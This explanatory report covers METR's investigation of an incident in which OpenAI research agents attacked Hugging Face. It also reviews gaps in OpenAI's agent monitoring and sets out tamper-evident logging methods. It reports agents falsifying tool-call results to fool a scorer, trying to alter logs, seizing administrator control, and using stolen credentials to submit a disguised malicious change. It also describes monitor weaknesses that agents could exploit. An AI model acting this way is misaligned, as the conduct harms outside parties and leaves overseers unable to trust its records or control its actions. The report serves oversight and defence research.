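By July 19, agents had gained administrator control over the system that hosted the message board, so they could have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR considers a significant alteration unlikely because, in the transcripts it read, agents sometimes tried to delete or edit messages but never succeeded, and they had little reason to alter them. But METR had no transcripts from July 19, when an alteration would have been easiest. An earlier copy would have removed much of this doubt, but OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

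The copy also covers only one location. Agents had started another board about five hours before the main one, and they exchanged some files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the copied location contains at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the software store. METR's understanding is consistent with that figure, but METR did not investigate it carefully.

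Fewer records survive from the weeks before. When OpenAI replaced the software store on July 6, the new one started without the old messages. OpenAI states that it preserved the old store's data, but the investigators saw no records of board activity between June 26 and July 6, and only one transcript from before the replacement. For that period, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing.

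### Falsified tool calls

METR found that agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or just over 7 percent, so the recorded command or result did not match what had happened. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents wanted to deceive a scorer that they wrongly imagined was reading their transcripts, and they seldom wrote about deceiving people. METR also found that they showed no interest in disguising their chain of thought, and OpenAI likewise describes them as highly explicit there about their attempts to deceive the scorer.

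The figure of 96 is a minimum. METR's search missed several cases that investigators knew about from other evidence, and more careful falsification would have been harder to find. METR doubts that agents achieved anything on a larger scale, because it would then expect to find moderately skilled attempts too, and it found none. This argument is reasonable for the week METR studied but weaker for the days after July 13, when agents took control of more of OpenAI's own systems.

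OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This appears to contradict METR, which found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a separate log, but METR guesses that a grading model would have read the same kind of transcript that METR received. OpenAI may instead mean that no agent rewrote an entry after the harness had recorded it, and METR found no successful case of that either. Neither report settles the question, but METR's finding deserves more weight until OpenAI explains the difference, because METR gives a count, describes its search and provides an example.

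### How complete was the final set?

METR repeated its tracing test on the full set of about 1,300 transcripts. It again randomly selected 100 messages that agents posted between July 7 and July 13, excluding pieces of files. An AI model then searched every transcript for the exact tool call that wrote each message, and tried other methods when the first search failed.

The search found the tool call for 93 of the 100 messages. For six more, it identified the likely author, or an agent whose program had posted the message, but not the moment of posting. Three of these six messages appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after the agent's transcript had ended. The search found no author for the remaining message.

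METR concludes that agents in the set produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, since 99 of the 100 messages came from them. It also concludes that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of that activity, since they contained the actual posting of 93 of the messages. METR's separate estimate of the losses from resets is consistent with this.

Because the sample was only 100, finding 93 is compatible with a true share of about 86 to 97 percent. The sample also came from the copied board, so it could not include messages that agents had sent elsewhere or deleted before July 20. An agent that did important work without posting about it would not affect the result. The test shows that the set contained nearly all the authors and most of what they posted, which is a great improvement on 30 percent, but it does not measure how much of the whole attack the investigators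 could see.

### Reading transcripts with AI analysts

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Three people could not read them in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed other agents. By the third visit, OpenAI allowed the investigators to process 400 million tokens a minute.

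The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. For each stretch of transcript, an AI model listed the entries that showed the behaviour, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a summary. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and METR admits it had to defer substantially to the analysts.

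The investigators caught several errors, some only after a while. An analyst preparing an early chart missed a large amount of data. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. METR expects that further errors remain, and believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of those it found.

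The analysts also tended to accept an agent's own view of its conduct. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked by METR to review the case, replied that the first might have overstated the concern, because the agent had approval from other agents on the message board.

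METR does not establish why this happened. One likely reason is that a transcript describes events in the agent's own words and includes a justification for nearly every action. An analyst that reads millions of these words has little else to judge them against unless its instructions supply an outside standard. METR also warns that reading about agents that cooperated to break rules might have made the analyst more inclined to do the same. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice the analyst lying but is not confident that it would have detected a lie.

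These weaknesses most affect claims that something was rare, such as the finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people, because an AI analyst that interprets agents' behavior charitably will miss those cases. OpenAI also reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, which offers some support for the finding, but its staff relied on automated searches too. The figure of 700 attackers depends on a model's classification, but it is large enough that many errors would not change the overall picture. The quotations that the investigators read themselves are strong evidence of what particular agents wrote.

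### The terms OpenAI set

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. It said it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to the software store on June 26 and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The chosen period left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. METR had wanted such investigations to cover how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, but the agreement excluded these questions.

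OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed at most 30 raw excerpts from the chain of thought, so METR paraphrased others and marked where it was unsure of the meaning. OpenAI also withheld details of how it had trained the research model and how often sandboxes reset. METR states at the top of its report that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Readers cannot check this or compare the paraphrases with the originals.

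The investigators also had difficulty checking their own work because the data stayed at OpenAI and they wrote much of the report elsewhere, between visits and after the last one. In several places, they acknowledged that they could no longer confirm a detail, such as which agent had written a quoted passage or whether an agent had carried out a risky experiment. They also could not recall some of the searches from their first visit.

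Forlini also notes that OpenAI's public report omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents and, unlike Hugging Face's account of the attack, contains no code. METR examined the instructions and reports that the researchers told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that other approaches would fail. Without the full text, outsiders cannot judge whether other wording encouraged the agents to keep going regardless of the consequences.

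A more serious objection is that OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the period, supplied the evidence and approved the text. METR acknowledges the pressure this creates. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions and argue that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable. They add that OpenAI answered questions freely and supplied more data when asked. In a summary of the findings, METR and Redwood call the access to staff and transcripts an "excellent precedent".

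The defence is convincing on the agents' behaviour. The investigators found that their evidence was incomplete, said so in their drafts, and obtained a set more than four times as large. They also published a finding about falsified records that fits poorly with OpenAI's own report. But they had no mandate to examine the company's conduct. May 26 fell outside the agreed dates, and none of the seven questions covered OpenAI's response on June 27 and July 5, which fell within them. The only published explanation of why the early signals did not stop the agents is therefore OpenAI's own, and the company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

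## How can anyone tell that a record was complete and true when it was made?

Protecting a stored log cannot correct entries that were false when the harness wrote them, or add steps that were never recorded. The records of the Hugging Face attack had both problems, because some agents falsified tool calls, and sandbox resets removed other steps.

Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents have left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning because current models are fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from people. Companies cannot count on this to last. Rein wants them to treat an agent's transcript, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and to protect the systems that record and display this input, which are critical to security. One way is to record the same events in several places, including at least one the agent cannot reach.

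### Four places to record from

| Place | What a recorder there sees | What it misses | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's workspace (the machine where its commands run) | Programs started, files opened and changed | What the model read and reasoned | The agent, or anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| The harness | Instructions, the model's text, tool calls and results | What a command did beyond the result it returned | The harness's operator, or an agent that can reach the harness or falsify results |
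| The server that runs the model | All text that enters and leaves the model | Whether the harness carried out a call, and what the call really did | The company that runs the server, or an intruder on it |
| The network boundary | The destination, time and size of each outside connection | Everything that stays inside, and usually the contents of encrypted traffic | Network administrators, or an agent that finds another way out |

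Three of these recorders would have captured the invented coding agent opening the password file. The workspace recorder would record a program opening the file, the harness would record the call and its 38 lines of results, and the model server would record those lines in the model's next input. The network gateway would record nothing, because the file never left the firm.

Suppose the agent had instead written a test script that read the file, then asked the harness to run the tests. The harness and the model server would record "tests passed", preceded by the text of the script if the agent wrote it through a tool call. Only the workspace recorder would show directly that the script had opened the file. If the script had also sent the passwords to an outside address, the gateway would record a connection that was missing from the transcript.

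The workspace gives the most direct view of what a command did, but it is also where an agent can most easily interfere. Sending each entry to another machine immediately protects the entries already sent, but an agent with administrator rights could still stop the recorder or give it false information.

The model server is usually harder for the agent to reach, and it may belong to a different organisation. If a bank runs its own harness and pays an AI developer for access to a model, the bank holds the transcript and the developer may hold a log of the same text. Neither could change its copy without contradicting the other's. This safeguard is absent when one company runs both the harness and the model server, as OpenAI did in July.

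A gateway can also attribute traffic to the wrong source. OpenAI's agents used an internal software store as a route into the network, and a gateway on the far side of such a store would log the agents' traffic as coming from the store.

### Forty tool calls and 43 connections

Suppose the harness recorded 40 tool calls for one run and the gateway recorded 43 connections from the same sandbox. To find out whether any calls are missing, the investigator has to match individual entries by time and destination. The totals can differ even when both records are complete, because reading a file needs no connection and installing software may need dozens.

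| What the harness lists | Tool calls | Matching connections |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading files, editing code and running tests | 29 | 0 |
| Opening web pages | 9 | 9 |
| Installing software | 1 | 30 |
| Uploading a report, with the result "upload complete" | 1 | 0 |
| No matching tool call | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 43 |

One of the four unmatched connections came from the sandbox setting its clock. The other three went to a file-sharing site while the agent was running tests, which should not have needed the internet. The upload is also suspicious, because the harness recorded a success but the gateway recorded no connection. The reported success may be false, or the file may have gone to an internal server whose traffic does not cross the gateway. Comparing only the totals would not have revealed the upload problem.

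The other two records can narrow down the explanations. The workspace recorder may show which program opened the three connections. If the model server's log contains 41 tool calls, the harness failed to record one. If it contains 40, the investigator should read the test script.

This works only if the clocks agree closely and the gateway can distinguish the sandboxes, for example because each has its own network address. The records must also be independent, because their agreement proves little if one administrator can edit both logs or if one log takes its entries from the other. METR relied on such independence when it checked OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' message board.

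### Making gaps visible

A recorder can also number its entries so that a gap, such as 212 followed by 214, shows that one is missing. The counter should sit outside the sandbox, because resetting the sandbox could otherwise set the counter back too. If that happened, a repeated number would still reveal the reset, provided both entries with that number survived.

Numbering cannot reveal a loss at the end of a log. If the last entry is number 214, the agent may have finished, or the recorder may have crashed. To distinguish the two, the recorder can write a "still running" entry at fixed intervals, perhaps every 30 seconds, and a closing entry that records why the run ended. If the entries stop without a closing entry, something has failed, and staff can investigate while other evidence is fresh. Closing entries might have explained why many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack stop at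 the same moment.

A whole run can also be missing, and the company cannot detect that from numbers within each run. It needs a count from another system. If the software that starts agents reports 10,000 runs and the store has received 9,940 transcripts, 60 are missing, and the company can use a list of run identifiers to find out which ones. The company can do the same for its monitor by counting the events that should have reached it, the events it scored and the events on which it failed.

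All these methods detect losses between the recorder and the store. They cannot detect an action that the recorder did not capture, and whoever controls the recorder can produce a false series with no gaps. Someone who deletes stored entries can also renumber the rest, unless hashes link the entries.

### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tried to establish how much of OpenAI's agent activity its monitor covered. The exercise, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), was separate from the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They worked with an escort, on OpenAI devices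 that never left the premises.

The researchers' main estimate covered only agents running on OpenAI's strongest models, those at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. They estimated that 75 to 94 percent of this internal traffic was eligible for monitoring, the broadcaster CNA reported on October 22. The monitor was not intended to cover the other 6 to 25 percent.

Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), an account from a site that tracks incidents with AI agents, explains that "eligible" traffic is traffic OpenAI meant to send to the monitor. Some of it could still go unmonitored if errors, bugs or heavy load stopped it from arriving. The estimate also leaves out agents on an internal research service whose size the researchers could not determine. Training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for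 its actions, were not covered when the exercise began, although OpenAI told METR that it had monitored some of them between March and June.

Coverage of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looked much better at first, with 99.2 percent of internal traffic eligible for monitoring. But the monitor had been skipping one type of event, which METR estimated left around 10 percent of the eligible traffic unmonitored between May and July. The estimate is very uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it. A running count of eligible and scored events would have supplied that data. OpenAI's staff had found the problem before the exercise and fixed it during it.

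Bot Mutiny also points out that OpenAI had said in March that less than 0.1 percent of coding-agent traffic was outside its monitor's coverage. The two figures cover different months, so both may have been right. But a company's figure for one month is weak evidence about the next, particularly while the company is changing its systems.

The researchers also found several weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid the monitor or hide some of their actions from it, and they could not check whether any agent had done so. But the information they saw suggested that the monitor failed on less than 0.2 percent of requests, and it received everything the agents had seen, with a few minor exceptions.

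The public knows only a small part of this work. OpenAI's researchers and security staff received the full 61-page report, and the leaders of METR and Redwood received a version that OpenAI had redacted to 38 pages. METR had agreed in advance to publish only a brief summary, from which OpenAI could remove anything it judged confidential or sensitive. Unlike in some of its other work, METR needed OpenAI's consent to describe what had been removed. METR endorses each finding it published, but outsiders cannot tell which findings were left out.

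OpenAI told the researchers that it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* also quotes OpenAI as saying that the "findings helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system". METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. Their figures describe the system up to July 21, so they do not show how much OpenAI monitors now.

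METR (2026) had already reported on a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, which produced a 26-page internal report and also found new weaknesses. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims for outside evaluators to test inside AI companies. The first is that monitors run wherever a company uses its models internally. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of its monitor by METR, according to a company post quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

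### Recomputing a logged output

Even a complete log may record the wrong model or output. The server may have run an older version or a compressed copy of the stated model, or someone may have edited the output before it reached the log. An investigator can run the logged input through the stated model to see whether it produces the logged output.

Rerunning a model can't be expected to reproduce the recorded output exactly. Computers round their results as they add numbers, so the order of the additions changes the total slightly, and that order can depend on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and gave 80 different outputs.

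Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for this noise. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. In a common way of choosing, the server adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

The seed determines the noise, so if the record contains the seed and the temperature, a verifier can calculate the same totals with a trusted copy of the model. The verifier then subtracts the logged token's total from the highest total. If the highest total is 14.21 and the logged token's total is 14.19, the gap of 0.02 is probably rounding. If the logged token's total is 6.30, the stated model almost certainly did not choose that token with that seed. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the gaps from runs known to be honest.

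Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time. In honest runs, the verifier's choice matched the logged token more than 98 percent of the time. They scored detection on a scale where 1 means perfect separation between honest and altered runs, at settings that wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of honest batches. The method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens at detecting a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per number. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, when the honest runs came from different types of hardware, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server.

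These figures are better suited to checking a whole run than a single line, because over 95 percent of tokens may still match after small alterations, and one tool call may contain only a few dozen tokens. A version of the model from a week earlier might be similarly hard to distinguish. A forged sentence should be easier to detect, because it would contain many tokens that the model would not have picked with that seed.

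The method adds no extra work while the server generates text. The verifier needs computing time, but it can process a finished text several times faster than the server wrote it because it handles all the tokens together. A simpler test that doesn't use the seed needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect some changes. It is also easy to fool. The researchers reduced its accuracy almost to chance by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model.

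*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) applies the idea to a server that an attacker controls. The attacker tries to smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, and a separate, isolated server recomputes the answers to check for this. In the paper's example, the check increases the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The false-alarm rate is given as below 1 percent in the abstract but 0.01 percent in the introduction. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second, so a company should measure the rate itself before relying on the method.

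A quicker alternative is to store a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each output. Karvonen and colleagues could use such fingerprints to detect 4-bit compression from only two tokens. But the fingerprint proves less, because a dishonest company could write its own text, run the model over it and store a genuine fingerprint for text that the model did not generate.

Recomputation also requires the model. METR could not run OpenAI's research model after the Hugging Face attack, so it could not have checked the logged outputs this way. For a closed model, the company would have to do the check itself or let an outsider do it under supervision. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the company publish a hash of the model in advance, which commits it to one version without revealing the weights. The company would also log about one kilobyte of scores per token for later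 random audits. *IMMACULATE* describes this storage as negligible because the company can delete the scores if nobody asks for an audit within a set period. But a safety investigation may start after that period, and keeping the scores longer would take about three gigabytes for a transcript of three million tokens.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory remove the need to share the model, because they let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes (2,646 seconds) to prove one token from a model with 7 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to produce proofs for closed commercial models that anyone could check on an ordinary processor. Its proof would show that the company has a valid trace of the calculation, but not which chip ran it.

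### A signed statement from the hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's records and compare the hash with a list of approved software. Engineers call this remote attestation.

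Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so the protected area must include them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the main processor and the graphics processor each provide a report, and the links between them are encrypted.

A statement about the software at launch does not by itself identify the source of a particular output. *PAL*M* (2026) explains that a program can add data to the hardware's report while it runs. For an audit trail, the added data could be a hash of the weights, the input and the output. The company would store the signed report with the log entry, and an investigator could later check that the weights, input and output belong together without seeing the weights.

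The slowdown is modest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites under 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Signature checks have no false-alarm rate comparable to that of recomputation, because a signature either matches the report or does not. The risk lies in what the signature depends on, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists as the design of the protected area, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the hardware manufacturer.

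Physical access is the main weakness of attestation when the company under investigation owns the machines. *πCreds* (2026) notes that attackers have extracted signing keys by placing equipment between the processor and its memory, and that this "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". Manufacturers do not claim to protect against these attacks. A company with a stolen key could sign a statement about any model it chose. This would take skill and deliberate fraud, so attestation still offers good protection against mistakes, ordinary intruders and most employees. Attestation also has to be in place before the run, whereas an investigator can recompute an old output if the log has the right fields and the model still exists.

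Some proposals combine these methods. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a client repeats selected parts of the calculation inside a trusted execution environment and checks them against hashes the provider made when it first ran the calculation, allowing for small rounding differences.

Both methods take the logged input as given. If an agent falsifies the result of a command and the harness passes it to the model, the model's next output will still pass either check, because the model did receive that result. The methods also can't show that the harness carried out the tool call the model requested, or that the output was safe, since a dangerous command is still a genuine output if the stated model wrote it.

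They also cannot reveal outputs that nobody logged. A company could run the same model on a second server that keeps no records, and every entry from the first server would still pass. To find the second server, an investigator would need to compare the logged work with a figure from outside the log, such as the total processor time the company used.

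## How can a stored log reveal that it has been altered?

Someone can still change an accurate entry after the harness has written it. In the invented case, the administrator who gave the coding agent access to the password folder might edit the log so that the agent appears to have opened a harmless file. Ordinary storage may keep no trace of this edit. A tamper-evident log lets a later checker detect the edit but does not prevent it.

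Logs that reveal alterations rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash from any amount of data. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to construct a text that produces a given hash.

### A chain of four records

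A hash chain links each record to all the records before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)

H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The table shows four records from the invented run, with made-up four-character hashes for readability. The last column gives the hashes that result if the administrator changes record 2 to "Agent opens shared/readme.txt".

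| Record | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the import program | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent opens shared/passwords.txt | 4af0 | d316 |
| 3 | Agent corrects the database address | b92d | 81c7 |
| 4 | Agent reports the new address | 05e8 | e05b |

If the administrator changes only the text of record 2, a checker who recalculates its hash gets d316, but the log still contains 4af0. The administrator could replace 4af0 with d316, but then record 3's stored hash no longer matches, because it was calculated from 4af0. To remove every mismatch, the administrator has to recalculate all the hashes from record 2 to the end.

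Someone who controls the whole log can do this easily, since an ordinary computer can calculate millions of hashes a second. The new chain ends in e05b and passes every internal check. Only a person who had kept the original final hash, 05e8, could tell that anything had changed. Cutting off the end takes even less effort, because without record 4 the log is still a valid chain of three records, ending in b92d.

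A hash chain on its own therefore protects against someone who can alter some entries but not rewrite the rest. It offers little protection against the company or against an intruder with full control of the storage.

### Keys that the logging machine erases

The logging machine can make recalculation harder by adding a message authentication code, a tag that it calculates from a record and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for an edited record. But the logging machine has to hold the key, so an intruder who takes over the machine will find it.

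In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined a property called forward integrity, which protects the records made before a break-in. In a simple version, the machine uses a different key for each record. It calculates each new key from the old one, then erases the old one:

tag_i = MAC(key_i, record_i)

key_(i+1) = H(key_i)

Suppose an intruder breaks in just after the machine has tagged record 4. The machine now holds only key_5. The intruder can calculate key_6 and all later keys, but would have to reverse the hash function to recover key_2. The intruder therefore cannot forge a tag for an edited record 2. An auditor who has kept key_1 somewhere safe can calculate every later key and check all the tags.

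*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier entries, and that takes little computation. Hiding those entries would help in the invented case, where the log itself contains the 38 lines of passwords.

The same protection would apply if an agent gained administrator control of the machine that keeps its log, as OpenAI's agents did with the system that hosted their message board. The agent could write false entries from then on, but it could not change earlier entries without detection.

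Forward integrity does not protect the log from the company that keeps it, since anyone with key_1 can calculate every key and forge the whole log. Letting an outside auditor choose key_1 doesn't solve this, because the company's machine has to hold that key at the start and the company could copy it.

### Tagging records under heavy load

A logger also has to tag each record before an intruder can reach it. Many loggers queue events and process them a moment later, so an attacker who gains administrator rights quickly enough can alter the events before they are processed. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a Linux logger that closes this gap. Nitro monitors 68 kinds of system call (requests that programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file), so it would record what happens in an agent's workspace but not what the model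 read or wrote.

Nitro calculates the tag inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, as soon as it has created the record. It then replaces the key immediately, before the record waits in memory. It maintains one running tag that covers all the records so far, rather than storing a tag for each record, and occasionally saves an encrypted copy. An auditor can use these copies to narrow down where tampering began. Nitro encrypts them because an intruder who could read an old tag could delete all the records added after it and put the old tag in place of the current one.

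Nitro gives each processor core its own key and tag, because cores sharing a single running tag would have to wait their turn. On the 36-core test machine, its secret data took up about 1.2 kilobytes. An earlier system calculated its keys in advance and had to protect about 3.2 megabytes of them. A larger secret is more exposed to attacks that infer it from a computer's behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on seven heavy workloads, including a simulated mail server, and repeated each test 30 times. Nitro lost between 0 and 2.2 percent of the log data, while QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident logger, lost between 31 and 98 percent. When the researchers added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without tamper protection, eAudit's losses rose from at most 5 percent to between 10 and 52 percent. They report that Nitro performs 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under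 heavy load and 2 to 10 times better on everyday tasks such as web browsing.

If a logger routinely drops most of its entries under load, an investigator can't treat a missing entry as a sign of tampering, and an attacker could overload the machine on purpose. With Nitro, overload is a much less plausible explanation for a missing entry, though a 2 percent loss could still include one important event.

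A variant called Nitro-R saves more time by discarding repeated entries before tagging them. The researchers recommend the standard version where the log's integrity matters most. For AI agents, repeated entries may be evidence, for example if an agent reads a file every few seconds to check whether anyone has changed the passwords.

### Storage that refuses to delete

Nitro can reveal that an intruder has wiped the log, but it cannot prevent the loss. Write-once storage prevents it by blocking changes to a record, or its deletion, until a set period has passed. Some systems that Zhao and colleagues describe send each event to a separate hardware device as it occurs. This leaves an intruder no time to interfere, but the computer has to wait for each record to reach the device, which slows it down under load.

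The protection depends on the storage administrator, who decides which records go there and how long they stay locked, and who may be able to override the lock. Some products have a stricter setting that stops even the administrator from shortening this period. An outsider still has to take the company's word that this setting was on and that the company did not fill a second store with a different version of the records.

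*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) treats a hash chain with write-once storage as sufficient for internal audits. That is reasonable when a company is investigating an intruder or an employee who cannot control the storage. When the company itself is under investigation, outsiders need a commitment to the log's contents that the company can no longer change.

### A tree of eight records

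An outsider could keep the final hash of a chain, but checking an early record against it would require every later record too, because the final hash depends on all of them. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter by combining hashes in pairs.

Suppose the log has grown to eight records. The letters a to h are the records' hashes, and each longer name is the hash of the two below it, so ab = H(a || b).

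```
                 abcdefgh
               /          \
           abcd            efgh
          /    \          /    \
        ab      cd      ef      gh
       /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
      a    b  c    d  e    f  g    h
      1    2  3    4  5    6  7    8
```

The top hash, called the root, depends on every record. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the company supplies the record and three hashes: a, cd and efgh. The checker calculates b from the record and works upwards:

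1. ab = H(a || b)
2. abcd = H(ab || cd)
3. root = H(abcd || efgh)

If the result matches the root the checker already holds, record 2 is in the log exactly as the company presented it. This is an inclusion proof. If the company presented the version with the harmless file name, the checker would get a different b and therefore a different root.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the checker kept the root when the log had six records, and now receives the root for eight. The company supplies abcd, ef and gh, and the checker calculates both roots:

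- old root = H(abcd || ef)
- new root = H(abcd || H(ef || gh))

If both roots match, the company has only added records 7 and 8. If it had edited record 2 in the meantime, matching the old root would require the original abcd and matching the new root would require a different one, so no set of three hashes could match both.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the exact rules for such trees. The rules require a different byte in front of the data when hashing a record than when combining two hashes, so nobody can pass off a combined hash as a record. The formulas above leave this byte out.

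Doubling the number of records adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof for a million records needs about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, the proof takes 640 bytes. A consistency proof for a log of this size needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. An investigator can therefore check one transcript against a log of a million without receiving the other 999,999, which matters when they contain customers' data.

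### Checkpoints and outside witnesses

These proofs work only if the checker has a root that the company cannot take back. The company provides one by sending a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's size and root, to parties outside its control. Once they hold the checkpoint, the company cannot edit or remove the records it covers without failing a later consistency proof.

The company can still edit a record without leaving a trace before the next checkpoint goes out. If the agent opens the password file at 09:14 and the next checkpoint goes out at 10:00, the company has 46 minutes to do this. Sending a checkpoint every minute would reduce this to less than a minute.

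A dishonest company could also keep two logs. It might show METR the checkpoints from the true log and show a regulator the checkpoints from a log with record 2 edited. Both would receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs, and neither would notice the edit unless they compared roots. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, calls this a split-view attack and discusses defences including direct exchange of checkpoints between users, outside witnesses, and blockchains.

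A witness is a server, run by another organisation, that adds its own signature to a checkpoint. Before signing, it requests a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it signed for that log. It needs to store only that checkpoint and never receives the records. According to *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* by Transparency.dev, a community of developers who build such logs, one witness can show that a log has only grown, but detecting split views takes several.

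In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda demonstrates the method on a small service that looks up people's encryption keys by email address. The service publishes a checkpoint only after at least two of three witnesses have signed it, which adds a delay of less than a second. The whole addition, including the log, took fewer than 500 lines of code. The witnesses also timestamp their signatures, so a user can notice if the service keeps presenting an old checkpoint to hide newer entries.

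If a log requires signatures from two of three witnesses, one dishonest witness can make a split view possible by signing both versions, because any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member. Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the service and one of the witnesses. If Geomys were dishonest, its witness could sign one version with the second witness and another with the third, and both would have enough signatures. This is a minor concern for a demonstration, but an AI company should not supply any of the witnesses that others rely on to check its log. With five outside witnesses and four required signatures, a split view would require at least three witnesses to sign both versions.

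The witnesses must also be independent of each other. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, but one team, TrustFabric, operates the whole network.

Suitable witnesses for an AI company might be a regulator, a university, an evaluator such as METR and a competing developer. Confidentiality is a weak reason for refusing to use them, because they would learn only how many records the company adds and when. This could reveal how heavily the company uses its agents, but not what the agents did.

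### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees in this way for more than ten years. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that websites are genuine. Organisations called certification authorities issue these certificates, and one that makes a mistake or is hacked may issue a certificate to an impostor. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for any that they did not request.

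When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed and dated promise to add the certificate to its tree within a fixed time. Anyone who holds the promise can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log cannot supply one, the promise is evidence that the log failed to add the certificate. An AI developer could similarly return a signed promise to log the request and the answer each time a bank's harness sends a request to its model. The bank could then prove that an entry was left out, which it could otherwise only suspect.

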